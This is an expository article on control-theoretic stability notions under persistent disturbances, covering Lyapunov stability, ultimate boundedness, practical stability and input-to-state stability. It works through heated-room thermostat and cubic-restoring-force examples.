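# Input-to-state stability and convergence under persistent disturbances

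## Returning to a target and staying near it

Stability theory studies how a changing system behaves around a condition it tends towards, such as a pendulum coming to rest or a heated room returning to its set temperature. Chen's *Stability of Nonlinear Systems* traces the subject back to Torricelli, who in 1644 studied the equilibrium of a rigid body under gravity, and to Lagrange, who in 1788 showed that a conservative mechanical system is stable where its potential energy is at a minimum. The modern theory starts with the doctoral thesis that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov finished in 1892.

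The best-known notion in this tradition, asymptotic stability, describes a system that returns to its target when nothing outside acts on it. Few real systems stay undisturbed for long, so control theorists also use notions that allow for persistent disturbances. Ultimate boundedness and practical stability require the system only to get near the target. Input-to-state stability relates the size of the remaining error to the size of the disturbance. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (Mironchenko, 2024) credits this notion to a 1989 paper by Eduardo Sontag. The choice among these notions matters for describing how thermostats and satellites pursue a target under persistent disturbance. It also matters for what Alex Flint calls an optimizing system, a physical process that moves predictably to a small target set from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations.

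The terminology needs some care. In *Stability, as told by its developers*, Loria and Panteley (2017) went back to the original texts because the fundamental concepts had become confused over the years and second-hand citations had compounded the errors.

### States, rules and targets

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the rule of motion and any outside influences, determines what the system does next. One temperature may be enough for a room. A pendulum needs two numbers, its angle and its angular velocity, because a pendulum swinging through the vertical will move differently from one hanging there at rest.

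A *differential equation*, x' = f(x), gives the rate at which the state x changes at each moment. A *discrete-time update*, x(n+1) = f(x(n)), gives the next state from the present one and suits processes that run in steps, such as algorithms. An *equilibrium* is a state that stays the same over time, so f(x) = 0 in continuous time and f(x) = x in discrete time. A system can have several equilibria. The pendulum has one hanging down and one balanced upright, though in practice we would not expect to find it upright.

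The *target* is the state or set of states that the system tends towards, and *error* means distance from it. When the target is a single equilibrium, mathematicians usually shift the coordinates so that it sits at zero and the error is |x|. The target can also be a set, such as a periodic orbit that a machine should follow. Distance is sometimes the wrong measure of error because part of the space is out of bounds. For example, a search over controller settings must keep to settings that stabilize the machine. For such cases, *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) uses a "size function", which is continuous, is zero on the target and positive elsewhere, and grows without limit as the state nears the edge of the permitted region or goes to infinity.

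### Staying near and coming back

Asymptotic stability combines two requirements, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, set out separately for an equilibrium at zero:

1. For every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a state starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. This is *stability in the sense of Lyapunov*.
2. There is some distance within which every starting state converges to the equilibrium as time goes on.

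A frictionless pendulum is stable at its lower equilibrium but does not converge to it, because a small nudge leaves it swinging in a small arc forever. A system can also converge without being stable, though this is less intuitive. Dahleh and colleagues give an example in the plane. In polar coordinates, the radius obeys r' = r(1 − r) and the angle obeys θ' = sin²(θ/2). Every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. But the angle never decreases, so a state that starts on the unit circle slightly past that point, however close, must travel all the way around the circle to reach it. Similarly, a room that heated up to 40 °C after every small draught would be poorly regulated even if it always returned to its set temperature.

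An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that converge to it. If the basin is the entire state space, the equilibrium is *globally* asymptotically stable. This property doesn't limit how slow the convergence can be. In Chen's example, the error shrinks like 1/(1 + t), with t in hours. It tends to zero, but a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 hours, and shrinking it by another factor of a hundred takes more than a year. *Exponential* stability rules out such slow convergence by requiring the error to stay below a constant times e^(−σt), for some positive rate σ.

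### One push, or pushing that does not stop

If someone opens a window for ten minutes and then closes it, the room is colder, but nothing outside continues to act on it. Mathematically, this is just a new starting state, and the two requirements above cover everything that follows. If the window stays ajar, an outside signal d(t), the *disturbance*, keeps entering the rule of motion, and the equation becomes x' = f(x, d).

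The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stability* makes the same distinction, between small perturbations of a system's initial position and small perturbations of its law of motion. According to Zappalà (1998), in *On Total Functional Stability with Two Measures*, Dubosin was the first to examine the second kind in a general form, followed by Malkin and Gorsin. Their notion is called *total stability*, and Cantarelli and Zappalà (2010) restate its definition in *Stability properties of differential systems under constantly acting perturbations*. For every tolerance ε, there must be two positive numbers, δ₁ and δ₂, such that the error stays below ε for all time if the system starts within δ₁ of the target and the term added to its equation never exceeds δ₂. The added term need not vanish at the target, so the disturbed system may have no equilibrium there.

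Total stability already captures much of what one wants, since it guarantees nearness when convergence is no longer possible. But its definition requires only that some disturbance bound δ₂ exist, which could be tiny, and it leaves open what happens when the disturbance is larger or the start is far away. An engineer who knows how large the disturbance can get would want to go the other way, from the size of the disturbance to the size of the error.

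### A heated room

For one simple system that calculation takes a few lines. Let x be a room's deviation from its set temperature, in degrees, and suppose that

x' = −kx + d.

The term −kx is the heating's correction, which grows in proportion to how far the room is from its setting. The positive constant k measures how strong the correction is for each degree of difference. The disturbance d is the combined effect of weather, sunlight, open doors and visitors, expressed as the rate in degrees per hour at which they would warm or cool the room if the heating did not respond.

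With d = 0, the solution is x(t) = e^(−kt)x(0). If k = 0.5 per hour, a deviation of any size halves about every 83 minutes. The set temperature is therefore globally asymptotically stable, and the convergence is exponential.

Now let d act. Multiplying the equation by e^(kt) and moving the x term to the left turns the left side into the derivative of e^(kt)x(t), and the right side into e^(kt)d(t). Integrating from 0 to t and dividing by e^(kt) gives

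x(t) = e^(−kt)x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) d(s) ds.

The integral adds up all past disturbances, each of which has faded since it occurred at the same rate as the starting error fades. The trouble is that new ones keep arriving. If |d| never exceeds D, the integral is at most D times ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) ds, which equals (D/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) and so stays below D/k. Hence

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−kt)|x(0)| + D/k.

With D = 1 °C per hour, the second term is 2 °C. If the room starts 10 °C too cold, about half a degree of that original error remains after six hours and practically none after twelve, but the bound never drops below 2 °C. A better estimate could not remove this 2 °C, because under a steady draught of −1 °C per hour the room settles at a globally stable equilibrium exactly 2 °C below its setting, where the heating's correction of +1 °C per hour cancels the draught.

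A disturbance that changes sign can cause a smaller deviation than a constant one of the same strength. If d varies smoothly between −1 and +1 °C per hour over a daily cycle, the room temperature eventually swings about 1.8 °C either side of its setting. If the cycle lasts one hour, the swing is only about 0.16 °C, because the disturbance reverses before its effect can build up. D/k is the worst case over all disturbances that stay within the limit.

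With one reading an hour, the same room follows the discrete-time equation x(n+1) = 0.607x(n) + w(n), where 0.607 is e^(−0.5) and w(n) is the net effect of the past hour's disturbance, at most 0.787 °C. Summing the geometric series gives a lasting error of at most 0.787/(1 − 0.607), which is again 2 °C.

Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the estimate for any linear system x' = Ax + Bu that is stable without input, where A and B are matrices and u is the input. The error is at most a decaying multiple of the starting error plus a constant times the largest input. The constant is ‖B‖ ∫₀^∞ ‖e^(sA)‖ ds, which is 1/k for the room. Stability without disturbance therefore guarantees bounded error under bounded disturbance in linear systems, which makes a separate theory almost unnecessary for them. This inference can fail for nonlinear systems. Dashkovskiy's *Introduction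 to input-to-state stability* (2025) points out that a nonlinear system can be globally asymptotically stable without input and still become unbounded under a bounded input.

### Comparison functions

The decaying exponential and the straight-line dependence on D are specific to linear equations. To state bounds of the same shape for other systems, control theorists use *comparison functions*, whose definitions Mironchenko lists. A function is of *class K* if it is continuous, strictly increasing, and zero at zero. It is also of *class K-infinity* if it grows without bound, as r/k does but r/(1 + r) does not. A function β(r, t) is of *class KL* if it is of class K in r and, for any fixed r > 0, decreases strictly to zero as t grows.

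One can picture a class KL function as a sheet of cloth pegged to the ground along one edge. The cloth rises with distance r from that edge, and as time passes it sinks towards the ground everywhere. The height of the cloth above r is the most error that a system starting with error r can still have. Global asymptotic stability then takes a single line:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) for every start and every t ≥ 0.

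Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, stresses that this is equivalent to the older ε-δ definition. The function's value at t = 0 limits how far the state can overshoot, which is the requirement to stay near the target, and its decay in t forces the state to converge. For the room, β(r, t) = re^(−kt).

This generality follows from Sontag's guiding principle that a notion of stability should be preserved under nonlinear changes of variables. An exponential bound with fixed constants may no longer hold after such a change, whereas a class KL bound still holds with a different class KL function.

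### Lyapunov functions

The room was easy because its equation has an explicit solution, and most nonlinear equations have none. Lyapunov's way round this was to look for a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and to show that it falls. Chen draws it as a bowl standing over the state space with its lowest point above the target. As the state moves about below, the corresponding point on the bowl's surface slides steadily downhill, and it can only be heading for the bottom. The condition is

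V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x other than the target,

where ∇V is the gradient, the vector of V's slopes. Checking it takes only V and the rule f, with no need to know a single trajectory. In discrete time one checks instead that V at the next state is smaller than V at the present one. For the frictionless pendulum the natural choice of V is the mechanical energy, which stays constant, and a V that merely never rises proves stability in the sense of Lyapunov without convergence.

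Dahleh and colleagues add that, for a global conclusion, V must grow without bound as the state goes to infinity. Otherwise V could level off far from the equilibrium, and a state could drift outwards forever while V kept decreasing. Finding a suitable V takes some ingenuity. Chen warns that a failed search proves nothing about the system, though by a theorem of Massera's, a Lyapunov function exists for any asymptotically stable equilibrium of a smooth system x' = f(x).

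For the room, we can use V = x². Without disturbance, V' = −2kx², which is negative everywhere except at the set temperature. With disturbance, V' = −2kx² + 2xd, which is at most −2k|x|(|x| − D/k) because |d| ≤ D. So V still falls whenever the error exceeds D/k, the same 2 °C as before, and this time we did not need to solve the equation. When the error is smaller than 2 °C, a strong enough disturbance can make V rise.

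## Ultimate boundedness and practical stability

The heated room's Lyapunov function V = x² falls whenever the error exceeds 2 °C, so the error eventually drops below any level above 2 °C and stays there. Such a level is an *ultimate bound*. It is used in place of convergence when a lasting disturbance prevents the error from converging to zero.

### Yoshizawa's definitions

Yoshizawa (1955), in *Note on the boundedness and the ultimate boundedness of solutions*, studied boundedness in order to find periodic solutions of second-order equations of the kind that describe driven oscillators. The solutions of x' = F(t, x) are *ultimately bounded* if there is a single number B such that every solution satisfies |x(t)| < B after some waiting time T, which may differ between solutions. The solutions are *uniformly* ultimately bounded if T depends only on the size of the starting error and not on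 the starting time t₀.

Yoshizawa's example of the difference is x' = −x/(t + 1), where the correction weakens over time. Its solution is x(t) = x(t₀)(t₀ + 1)/(t + 1). The error takes 9 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its initial value if the system starts at t₀ = 0, but 900 units if it starts at t₀ = 99. Every solution eventually falls below any bound B > 0, but no single waiting time works for all starting times.

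Hassan Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems* defines the uniform version, with a limit c on the starting error. For every a below c, there must be a time T after which all solutions that started within a of the target stay inside the bound. If c can be arbitrarily large, the ultimate bound is global.

Ultimate boundedness alone does not limit how far the state may move before it returns. Yoshizawa regarded ultimate boundedness as the counterpart of asymptotic stability, and suggested adding such a limit to the definition to complete the analogy. Auslander and Seibert (1964), in *Prolongations and stability in dynamical systems*, made the analogy exact for time-invariant systems. Adding a point at infinity to the state space and reversing time turns ultimate boundedness into asymptotic stability of that point. They also proved that every such ultimately bounded system has a compact set that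 is globally asymptotically stable. A system that stays near a point without converging to it therefore still converges to a set, though that set may be large.

### From a Lyapunov function to a bound

For the room, the radius outside which V falls is also the ultimate bound. With more than one state variable the two can differ. Suppose that

a|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ b|x|²

for positive constants a and b. Suppose also that, whatever the permitted disturbance, V falls at every state whose error is r or more, at a rate of at least W(x), where W is continuous and positive. It is tempting to conclude that the error ends up below r. But the state moves downhill on V, which need not bring it closer to the target at every moment. What it enters, and then cannot leave, is a *level set* of V, meaning all the states at which V is at most some number.

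The level we need is br². V is at most br² on the ball |x| ≤ r, so the level set V ≤ br² contains the entire ball, and outside this level set V always falls. A state that starts outside, at level V₀, moves through a closed and bounded region until V gets down to br². On that region W has a positive minimum c, so the descent takes at most (V₀ − br²)/c. On the edge of the level set b|x|² ≥ V = br², hence |x| ≥ r, so V is still falling there and the state cannot get out again. Everywhere inside, a|x|² ≤ V ≤ br², and therefore

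|x| ≤ r√(b/a).

For V = x₁² + 4x₂², a = 1 and b = 4. If V falls outside the radius r = 1, the ultimate bound is 2. The level set V ≤ 4 is an ellipse that extends 1 from the target in the x₂ direction and 2 in the x₁ direction. In the system x₁' = 2x₂ − εx₁, x₂' = −x₁/2 − εx₂, with ε small and positive, V' = −2εV, so V falls slowly while the state circulates. A state that starts at (0, 1) moves just inside the ellipse to near (2, 0), so its error nearly doubles even though V falls throughout. If a disturbance pushes V back up each time the state passes through the unit disc, the error can come close to 2 twice in every circuit indefinitely. The factor √(b/a) therefore reflects errors that can actually occur and is not just an artefact of the proof.

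The same steps give the bound α₁⁻¹(α₂(r)) whenever V lies between α₁(|x|) and α₂(|x|), where α₁ and α₂ are any class K-infinity functions, not just multiples of |x|². McNamee, Nili Ahmadabadi and Krstić (2025) use this general form repeatedly in *Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable*. Yoshizawa's 1955 theorem already has two separate radii, R and B. Every solution that starts beyond R reaches R within a time that depends only on its starting error, and afterwards stays within B. It is not enough that V never rises, because large swings may then never become small, as with the frictionless pendulum.

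### A thermostat with a dead band

Many household thermostats switch the heater on or off rather than adjusting it in proportion to the error. One set to 20 °C might switch the heater on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C. Between these temperatures, in the *dead band*, the heater stays as it was. If the room warms at 2 °C per hour with the heater on and cools at 1 °C per hour with it off, a room starting at 10 °C reaches 21 °C after five and a half hours. From then on, it repeatedly cools to 19 °C over two hours and warms back to 21 °C over one.

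The room temperature never converges. The set temperature is not an equilibrium, because a room at exactly 20 °C is always either warming or cooling. Yet from any starting temperature, the error eventually stays within 1 °C. If we count the switch position as part of the state, the room does converge to the closed cycle of temperatures and switch positions that it repeats every three hours.

Now suppose the weather adds d °C per hour to both rates. For any constant d between −2 and 1, the room still warms with the heater on and cools with it off, so only the timing changes. At d = −1, the room takes one hour to cool through the same two-degree range and two hours to warm back up. If d stays below −2, the room keeps cooling even with the heater on, and the bound fails.

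A narrower band reduces the error but causes more switching. With a band of 0.1 °C on either side of the setting, the undisturbed cycle takes 18 minutes instead of three hours. With no band, the heater would have to switch on and off without pause.

### The practical stability of 1961

In their 1961 monograph *Stability by Liapunov's Direct Method with Applications*, Joseph LaSalle and Solomon Lefschetz based a notion of stability on how much error is acceptable in practice. Most people, for example, would accept an error of 1 °C. The engineer first fixes a set of permitted initial states, a set of acceptable states and a limit on the disturbance. The system has *practical stability* if every trajectory from a permitted initial state remains within the acceptable set under every disturbance within the limit. Total stability requires only that some positive limits exist, however small.

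LaSalle, in *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, a lecture from October 1964, suggested that engineers should perhaps give up classical stability for a more practical concept. One of his reasons was that nobody knew how to get computers to produce Lyapunov functions for a general class of systems. He sketched a calculation for a system that has to get from its permitted starts into a target set within a given time. If V' ≤ −Φ(V), where Φ is positive, then V falls from V₀ to V₁ in at most

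∫ dv/Φ(v), taken from V₁ to V₀.

A disturbance that can add at most M to V' changes the integrand to 1/(Φ(v) − M).

For the proportionally heated room with k = 0.5 per hour, choosing V = |x| gives Φ(v) = 0.5v. Without disturbance, the error falls from 10 °C to 3 °C in 2 ln(10/3), or about 2.4 hours. With a disturbance of up to 1 °C per hour, M = 1 and the guaranteed time rises to 2 ln 8, or about 4.2 hours. If the acceptable error is 2 °C, the integral is infinite and there is no guaranteed time, which agrees with the room's lasting error. For harder systems, one still has to find V and Φ, and LaSalle called the scheme "easier said than done".

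Neither practical stability nor asymptotic stability implies the other. *Practical Stability and Lyapunov Functions* cites an example from the 1961 monograph, an aircraft that oscillates around a mathematically unstable path and still performs acceptably. Suppose the aircraft circles its intended path at a distance of r metres, with r' = r(1 − r²). The path is unstable because any small deviation grows. But the deviation settles at 1 metre, so the aircraft is practically stable if it may start up to 5 metres from the path and deviations of up to 5 metres are acceptable.

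The opposite case occurs when r' = −r(1 − (r/0.01)²). The path is asymptotically stable, and an aircraft that starts within a centimetre of it converges to it, but one that starts 2 centimetres away diverges. A pilot would not consider this stable, even though it meets both classical requirements. An asymptotically stable system can also fail in practice if a large overshoot takes the state outside the acceptable set on the way to the target.

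The 1961 notion also applies to walking robots. In *Reactive Gait Composition with Stability*, Narkhede, Motahar and colleagues (2023) study models of two-legged robots that change gait as they steer around moving obstacles. Each gait is a stable cycle, but the planner keeps switching gaits, so the robot never converges to any of them. Switching too often can even make it fall out of stable walking. They prove that the state remains within an explicitly calculated region if the robot takes enough strides between switches. The planner then needs to know only this minimum number of strides, not the details of the robot's balance.

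### Shrinking the neighbourhood with a parameter

The term "practical stability" has since acquired other meanings. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) defines an equilibrium as practically stable for a given precision ε′ if there is a distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε′ of it. Lyapunov stability requires such a δ for every positive ε′.

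Much of control theory uses the term for a family of systems with an adjustable parameter. McNamee and colleagues give a definition of *semiglobal practical asymptotic stability* that, for one parameter ε and a rule that does not change with time, comes to the following. There is a class KL function β such that, for every starting radius c₁ and every final radius c₂, one can find a threshold ε*. Whenever 0 < ε < ε* and |x(0)| ≤ c₁,

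|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + c₂ for all t ≥ 0.

The threshold depends on c₂, which makes the property *practical*, because a smaller final neighbourhood may need a smaller ε. It also depends on c₁, which makes the property *semiglobal*, because a larger range of initial conditions may need a smaller ε. The property is global if one threshold works for every c₁. If one threshold works for every c₂, the error converges to zero and the property becomes ordinary asymptotic stability.

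A small example with both kinds of dependence is

x' = −x + ε(1 + x²).

With ε = 0, the state converges to zero from every starting point. For ε between 0 and 0.5, there are two equilibria, close to ε and 1/ε when ε is small. All states below the upper equilibrium converge to the lower one, and all states above it diverge to infinity. At ε = 0.1, starting states up to about 9.9 end with an error of about 0.10. At ε = 0.01, starting states up to almost 100 end with an error of about 0.01. For any positive ε, the state never converges to zero and some starting states diverge. However, for any bounded range of starting states and any positive final error chosen in advance, a small enough ε brings every state in that range to within that error.

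This is weaker than it may sound, because ε must be chosen first. Once ε is fixed, a large enough push permanently takes the state past the upper equilibrium. Small parameters can also have drawbacks, as they did for the fast-switching thermostat. Algorithms that find an optimum by constant probing typically have this kind of stability, since the probing keeps them from settling.

### How much a bound is worth

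An ultimate bound is informative when it is much smaller than the range of initial states from which the system reaches it. Otherwise, it can be correct and still mean very little. For example, a marble in a randomly shaken closed box is ultimately bounded around any point in the box because it cannot get out.

Sometimes a bound is loose because of the analysis, not the system. In the plane, take x' = −x + d with |d| ≤ 1. The room's calculation also works here and gives a lasting error of at most 1, as does V = |x|². With V = x₁² + 4x₂² instead, V is guaranteed to decrease only where the error exceeds 1.25, and multiplying by √(b/a) = 2 gives a bound of 2.5. This bound is two and a half times as large for the same system, so a large calculated bound is poor evidence that the real error is large.

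The definition of ultimate boundedness contains a number B but no measure of the disturbance, so however tightly B is calculated, the definition does not require the error to shrink when the disturbance does. In the proportionally heated room, draught-proofing that halves D also halves the bound D/k, and the error goes to zero when the disturbance stops. In the room with the on-off thermostat, the temperature still swings by 1 °C either way on a day with no disturbance, yet both rooms are ultimately bounded.

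The bound has to depend on the disturbance to separate the two cases. *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties* (Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag, 2011) defines an *asymptotic gain* as a class K function γ such that the long-run error is at most γ(‖d‖), where ‖d‖ is the largest size of the disturbance. Since γ(0) = 0, a system with such a gain converges to its target when undisturbed. The proportionally heated room has the gain γ(s) = s/k, but the on-off thermostat has no asymptotic gain.

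## Input-to-state stability: definition and equivalent tests

An asymptotic gain limits the error only in the long run, without limiting how far the state strays first or for how long. *Input-to-state stability* (ISS) covers the entire trajectory with a single bound. Sontag introduced it in 1989 while working on coprime factorizations, which express a system as a quotient of two stable ones and help engineers describe all the controllers that stabilize it.

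### The definition

Take a system x' = f(x, d) that has an equilibrium at zero when undisturbed. It is ISS if there are a class KL function β and a class K-infinity function γ such that, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance, the solution exists for all t ≥ 0 and satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖),

where ‖d‖ is the largest size of the disturbance between time 0 and time t.

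When d = 0, only the first term remains, so an undisturbed ISS system is globally asymptotically stable. The second term, the gain, bounds the lasting error and does not depend on the initial state. For the proportionally heated room, β(r, t) = re^(−kt) and γ(s) = s/k.

ISS is a demanding property because the same β and γ must work for every initial state and every disturbance, however large. Small-disturbance ISS requires the bound only for disturbances below some fixed size, and integral ISS bounds the error by the accumulated disturbance instead of the peak disturbance.

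Since the rule of motion does not change with time, we can restart the clock at any time t₀. The bound then has x(t₀) in place of x(0) and counts only the disturbance since t₀. A storm in the first hour may push the room far from its setting, but a day later only the recent weather matters. If the disturbance dies away, the error does too, because restarting the clock late enough makes the second term as small as we like, and the first term then fades.

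The definition is equivalent if we replace the sum of the two terms with their maximum and double β and γ, because the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one. In that form, the error at any moment is below either a decaying bound set by the initial error or a level set by the disturbance.

### From the linear estimate to ISS

Why should a nonlinear theory use this particular bound? Sontag derives it from the estimate for stable linear systems,

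|x(t)| ≤ ce^(−λt)|x(0)| + c‖d‖,

by applying his principle that a notion of stability should survive nonlinear changes of variables. Suppose we describe the state by new coordinates z, with x = T(z), and the disturbance by v, with d = S(v). Both maps send zero to zero and are continuous with continuous inverses. They are also smooth in both directions away from zero. They may stretch or squeeze distances, but only within limits that comparison functions can express:

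α₁(|z|) ≤ |T(z)| ≤ α₂(|z|) and |S(v)| ≤ σ(|v|),

where all three functions are of class K-infinity. Substituting these into the linear estimate gives

α₁(|z(t)|) ≤ ce^(−λt)α₂(|z(0)|) + cσ(‖v‖).

To isolate |z(t)|, we apply α₁⁻¹ to both sides. Again because a + b is at most twice the larger of the two, α₁⁻¹(a + b) ≤ α₁⁻¹(2a) + α₁⁻¹(2b). The first term is a class KL function of |z(0)| and t, and the second is a class K-infinity function of ‖v‖, which gives the ISS bound.

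The heated room shows what happens to the gain. Let z be the cube root of the temperature deviation, so that x = z³. The room's bound becomes |z(t)|³ ≤ e^(−kt)|z(0)|³ + D/k, and taking cube roots gives

|z(t)| ≤ e^(−kt/3)|z(0)| + (D/k)^(1/3).

The room has not changed, but its gain is now a cube root instead of a straight line. If the definition allowed only linear gains, the room would be ISS in one set of coordinates but not in the other. Allowing nonlinear gains avoids this but makes ISS a qualitative property, which requires only that some β and γ exist, however large.

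Sontag cites a 1998 lemma of his that, for every class KL function β, there are class K-infinity functions α₁ and α₂ with β(r, t) ≤ α₂(α₁(r)e^(−t)). Every class KL bound is therefore at most an exponential decay in which α₁ rescales r and α₂ rescales the result.

### Testing for ISS with a Lyapunov function

Checking the definition directly would require knowing the solution for every disturbance. An *ISS-Lyapunov function* avoids this. It is a smooth Lyapunov function V that is unbounded as the state goes to infinity and satisfies

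V' = ∇V(x) · f(x, d) ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|)

for every x and d, where α and σ are of class K-infinity. In terms of energy, α(|x|) is the least that the system dissipates at error |x|, and σ(|d|) is the most that the disturbance can supply. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS if and only if it has such a function.

The proof that the function implies ISS takes only a few steps. Let |d| ≤ D. There are always class K-infinity functions α₁ and α₂ such that α₁(|x|) ≤ V ≤ α₂(|x|).

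1. Wherever α(|x|) ≥ 2σ(D), the dissipation is at least twice the supply, so V' ≤ −α(|x|)/2. This holds at every state whose error is at least r = α⁻¹(2σ(D)).
2. By the argument for ultimate bounds, the state ends up in the level set V ≤ α₂(r) and cannot leave it. The error there is at most α₁⁻¹(α₂(r)). Since r depends on D and vanishes with it, this expression is a class K-infinity function of D, and it serves as the gain.
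3. Until the state enters that level set, |x| ≥ α₂⁻¹(V), so V' ≤ −α(α₂⁻¹(V))/2. This inequality involves V alone. V therefore falls at least as fast as the solution of the corresponding equation in one variable, which decays to zero from every start and provides β.

Keeping D as a variable turns an ultimate bound for one known D into a bound for all disturbances at once.

The converse is much harder, because we must construct V knowing only that the ISS bound holds. For an undisturbed system, V can be built from the errors along the single trajectory from each state. Disturbances allow infinitely many trajectories from each state, and V must decrease along all of them while the error is large compared with the disturbance. The natural choice of V, a worst case over all these trajectories, may have corners where the gradient in the test does not exist, because a worst case of smooth functions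 need not be smooth.

Sontag and Wang avoided this problem by replacing d with δρ(|x|), where δ is any signal of size at most 1 and ρ is a class K-infinity function. The permitted disturbance then shrinks as the state nears the target. If ρ is small enough, the state converges to the target for every δ, at a rate that does not depend on δ. In the room example, ρ(r) = cr with c < k is small enough, because the disturbance can then never fully cancel the heating's correction. Lin, Sontag and Wang had proved that systems that converge uniformly in this way have a smooth Lyapunov function V. This V decreases whenever |d| ≤ ρ(|x|), that is, when the error |x| is at least ρ⁻¹(|d|), and a function with this property can be turned into one that satisfies the inequality above.

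### A cubic restoring force

Consider

x' = −x³ + d,

where the correction is the cube of the error. Let V = x²/2, so that V' = −x⁴ + xd. Young's inequality, which bounds a product by a sum of powers, gives xd ≤ x⁴/4 + (3/4)|d|^(4/3). Hence

V' ≤ −(3/4)x⁴ + (3/4)|d|^(4/3),

and V is an ISS-Lyapunov function. If |d| ≤ D, V falls whenever |x| exceeds D^(1/3). The level sets of V are intervals centred on the target, so no further factor enters, and the lasting error is at most D^(1/3). A constant disturbance of size D produces exactly this error, since the correction cancels it there.

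A disturbance of 8 therefore leaves an error of at most 2, and a disturbance of 0.001 leaves an error of up to 0.1. With the linear correction x' = −x + d, the corresponding bounds are 8 and 0.001. The cubic force resists large disturbances better than the linear one and small disturbances worse, because x³ is larger than x when x is above 1 and smaller when x is between 0 and 1. Reducing the lasting error tenfold requires reducing the disturbance a thousandfold. No linear gain c‖d‖ can bound the error in this system, because the ratio of error to disturbance grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks.

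For this system we can also find β. Write a for D^(1/3) and e for |x| − a, the part of the error that the disturbance cannot sustain. While e is positive, e' ≤ −(|x|³ − a³), and this is at most −e³ because (e + a)³ ≥ e³ + a³. Solving e' = −e³ and using e(0) ≤ |x(0)| gives

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|/√(1 + 2x(0)²t) + D^(1/3).

The first term is exactly the undisturbed solution. Like the gain, it behaves differently for large and small values, with large errors decaying quickly and small ones slowly. It is below 1/√(2t) for every starting error, so even a starting error of a million contributes less than 1 after half a unit of time. But without disturbance, the error takes 49.5 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.1, and another 4,950 to reach 0.01.

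### Long-run error plus undisturbed stability

As t goes to infinity, only the gain term remains in the ISS bound, so every ISS system has an asymptotic gain. In 1996, Sontag and Wang proved the less obvious converse, that a system is ISS if it has an asymptotic gain and its undisturbed equilibrium is Lyapunov stable.

Together, these two conditions imply a single β and γ for all starts and all disturbances, although they appear far too weak to do so. An asymptotic gain allows each trajectory its own waiting time, which might become arbitrarily long across disturbances of the same size. The stability condition concerns only d = 0 and starts close to the target. According to Sontag, the proof depends on a theorem relating two sets of possible motions. The first contains motions whose velocity at each moment is one the disturbance can produce, and the second also allows any average of those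 velocities.

This test is useful when one can estimate final errors but has no Lyapunov function. It also shows that the on-off thermostat is not ISS with respect to its set temperature, because that system has no asymptotic gain.

### Accumulated error and accumulated disturbance

Engineers often measure signals by their *energy*, the integral of their square over time, instead of their peak. A stable linear system satisfies

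∫₀ᵗ |x|² ds ≤ c|x(0)|² + c ∫₀ᵗ |d|² ds.

Changing coordinates as before replaces the squares with comparison functions:

∫₀ᵗ α(|x|) ds ≤ κ(|x(0)|) + ∫₀ᵗ σ(|d|) ds.

This *integral-to-integral estimate* also turns out to be equivalent to ISS. One direction follows at once from the ISS-Lyapunov function. Integrating V' ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|) and dropping V(x(t)), which is never negative, gives the estimate with V(x(0)) as the starting term. For the cubic system, it is

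∫₀ᵗ x⁴ ds ≤ (2/3)x(0)² + ∫₀ᵗ |d|^(4/3) ds.

Sontag calls the equivalence unexpected. The surprising direction is that the integral bound implies ISS, because a bound on an integral allows high peaks if they are short enough, whereas ISS limits every peak. But an integral bound that holds for all initial states and all disturbances also limits the peaks. The proof uses the 1996 result on asymptotic gains.

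### Turning the gain into 1

Nonlinear changes of coordinates lead from linear estimates to ISS. In 1999, Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, showed that one can also go back. If a system is ISS and the dimension n of its state space is neither 4 nor 5, there are new coordinates y for the state and v for the disturbance in which

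∫₀ᵗ |y|² ds ≤ |y(0)|² + ∫₀ᵗ |v|² ds.

All the constants are 1. The accumulated squared error is at most the squared starting error plus the accumulated squared disturbance.

The proof starts from an ISS-Lyapunov function V. Grüne and colleagues first rescale it to a function W that satisfies W' ≤ −W whenever the error is large compared with the disturbance. They then choose coordinates y in which the level sets of W are round spheres. In these coordinates, the error falls at least as fast as e^(−t) until it reaches a bound that depends on the disturbance. The derivative of |y|² is therefore at most −|y|² + σ(|d|) for some class K-infinity function σ. Finally, they rescale the disturbance d to v, with |v|² = σ(|d|), and integrate.

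The new coordinates can be very distorted. For the cubic system, one might try y = x|x| and |v| = |d|^(2/3), which turn the integral estimate above into

∫₀ᵗ y² ds ≤ (2/3)|y(0)| + ∫₀ᵗ v² ds.

The disturbance term matches the theorem, but the starting term contains |y(0)| instead of y(0)². A better estimate cannot fix this, because the system converges too slowly near its target. With no disturbance, the integral of y² over all time is x(0)²/2, which exceeds y(0)² = x(0)⁴ for every starting error below about 0.7.

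Grüne and colleagues handle the undisturbed cubic system with coordinates that greatly shrink small errors. One choice from their family is y = x²e^(−1/(2x²)) for positive x, with the sign reversed for negative x. Then y' = −(1 + 2x²)y, so y decays exponentially, but an error of 0.1 in x becomes about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ in y. The system still takes 4,950 units of time to reduce x from 0.1 to 0.01, because the new coordinates change only how the error is measured. A coordinate change that was smooth in both directions at the target could not produce exponential decay, because it would preserve the linear part of the dynamics there, which is zero for −x³.

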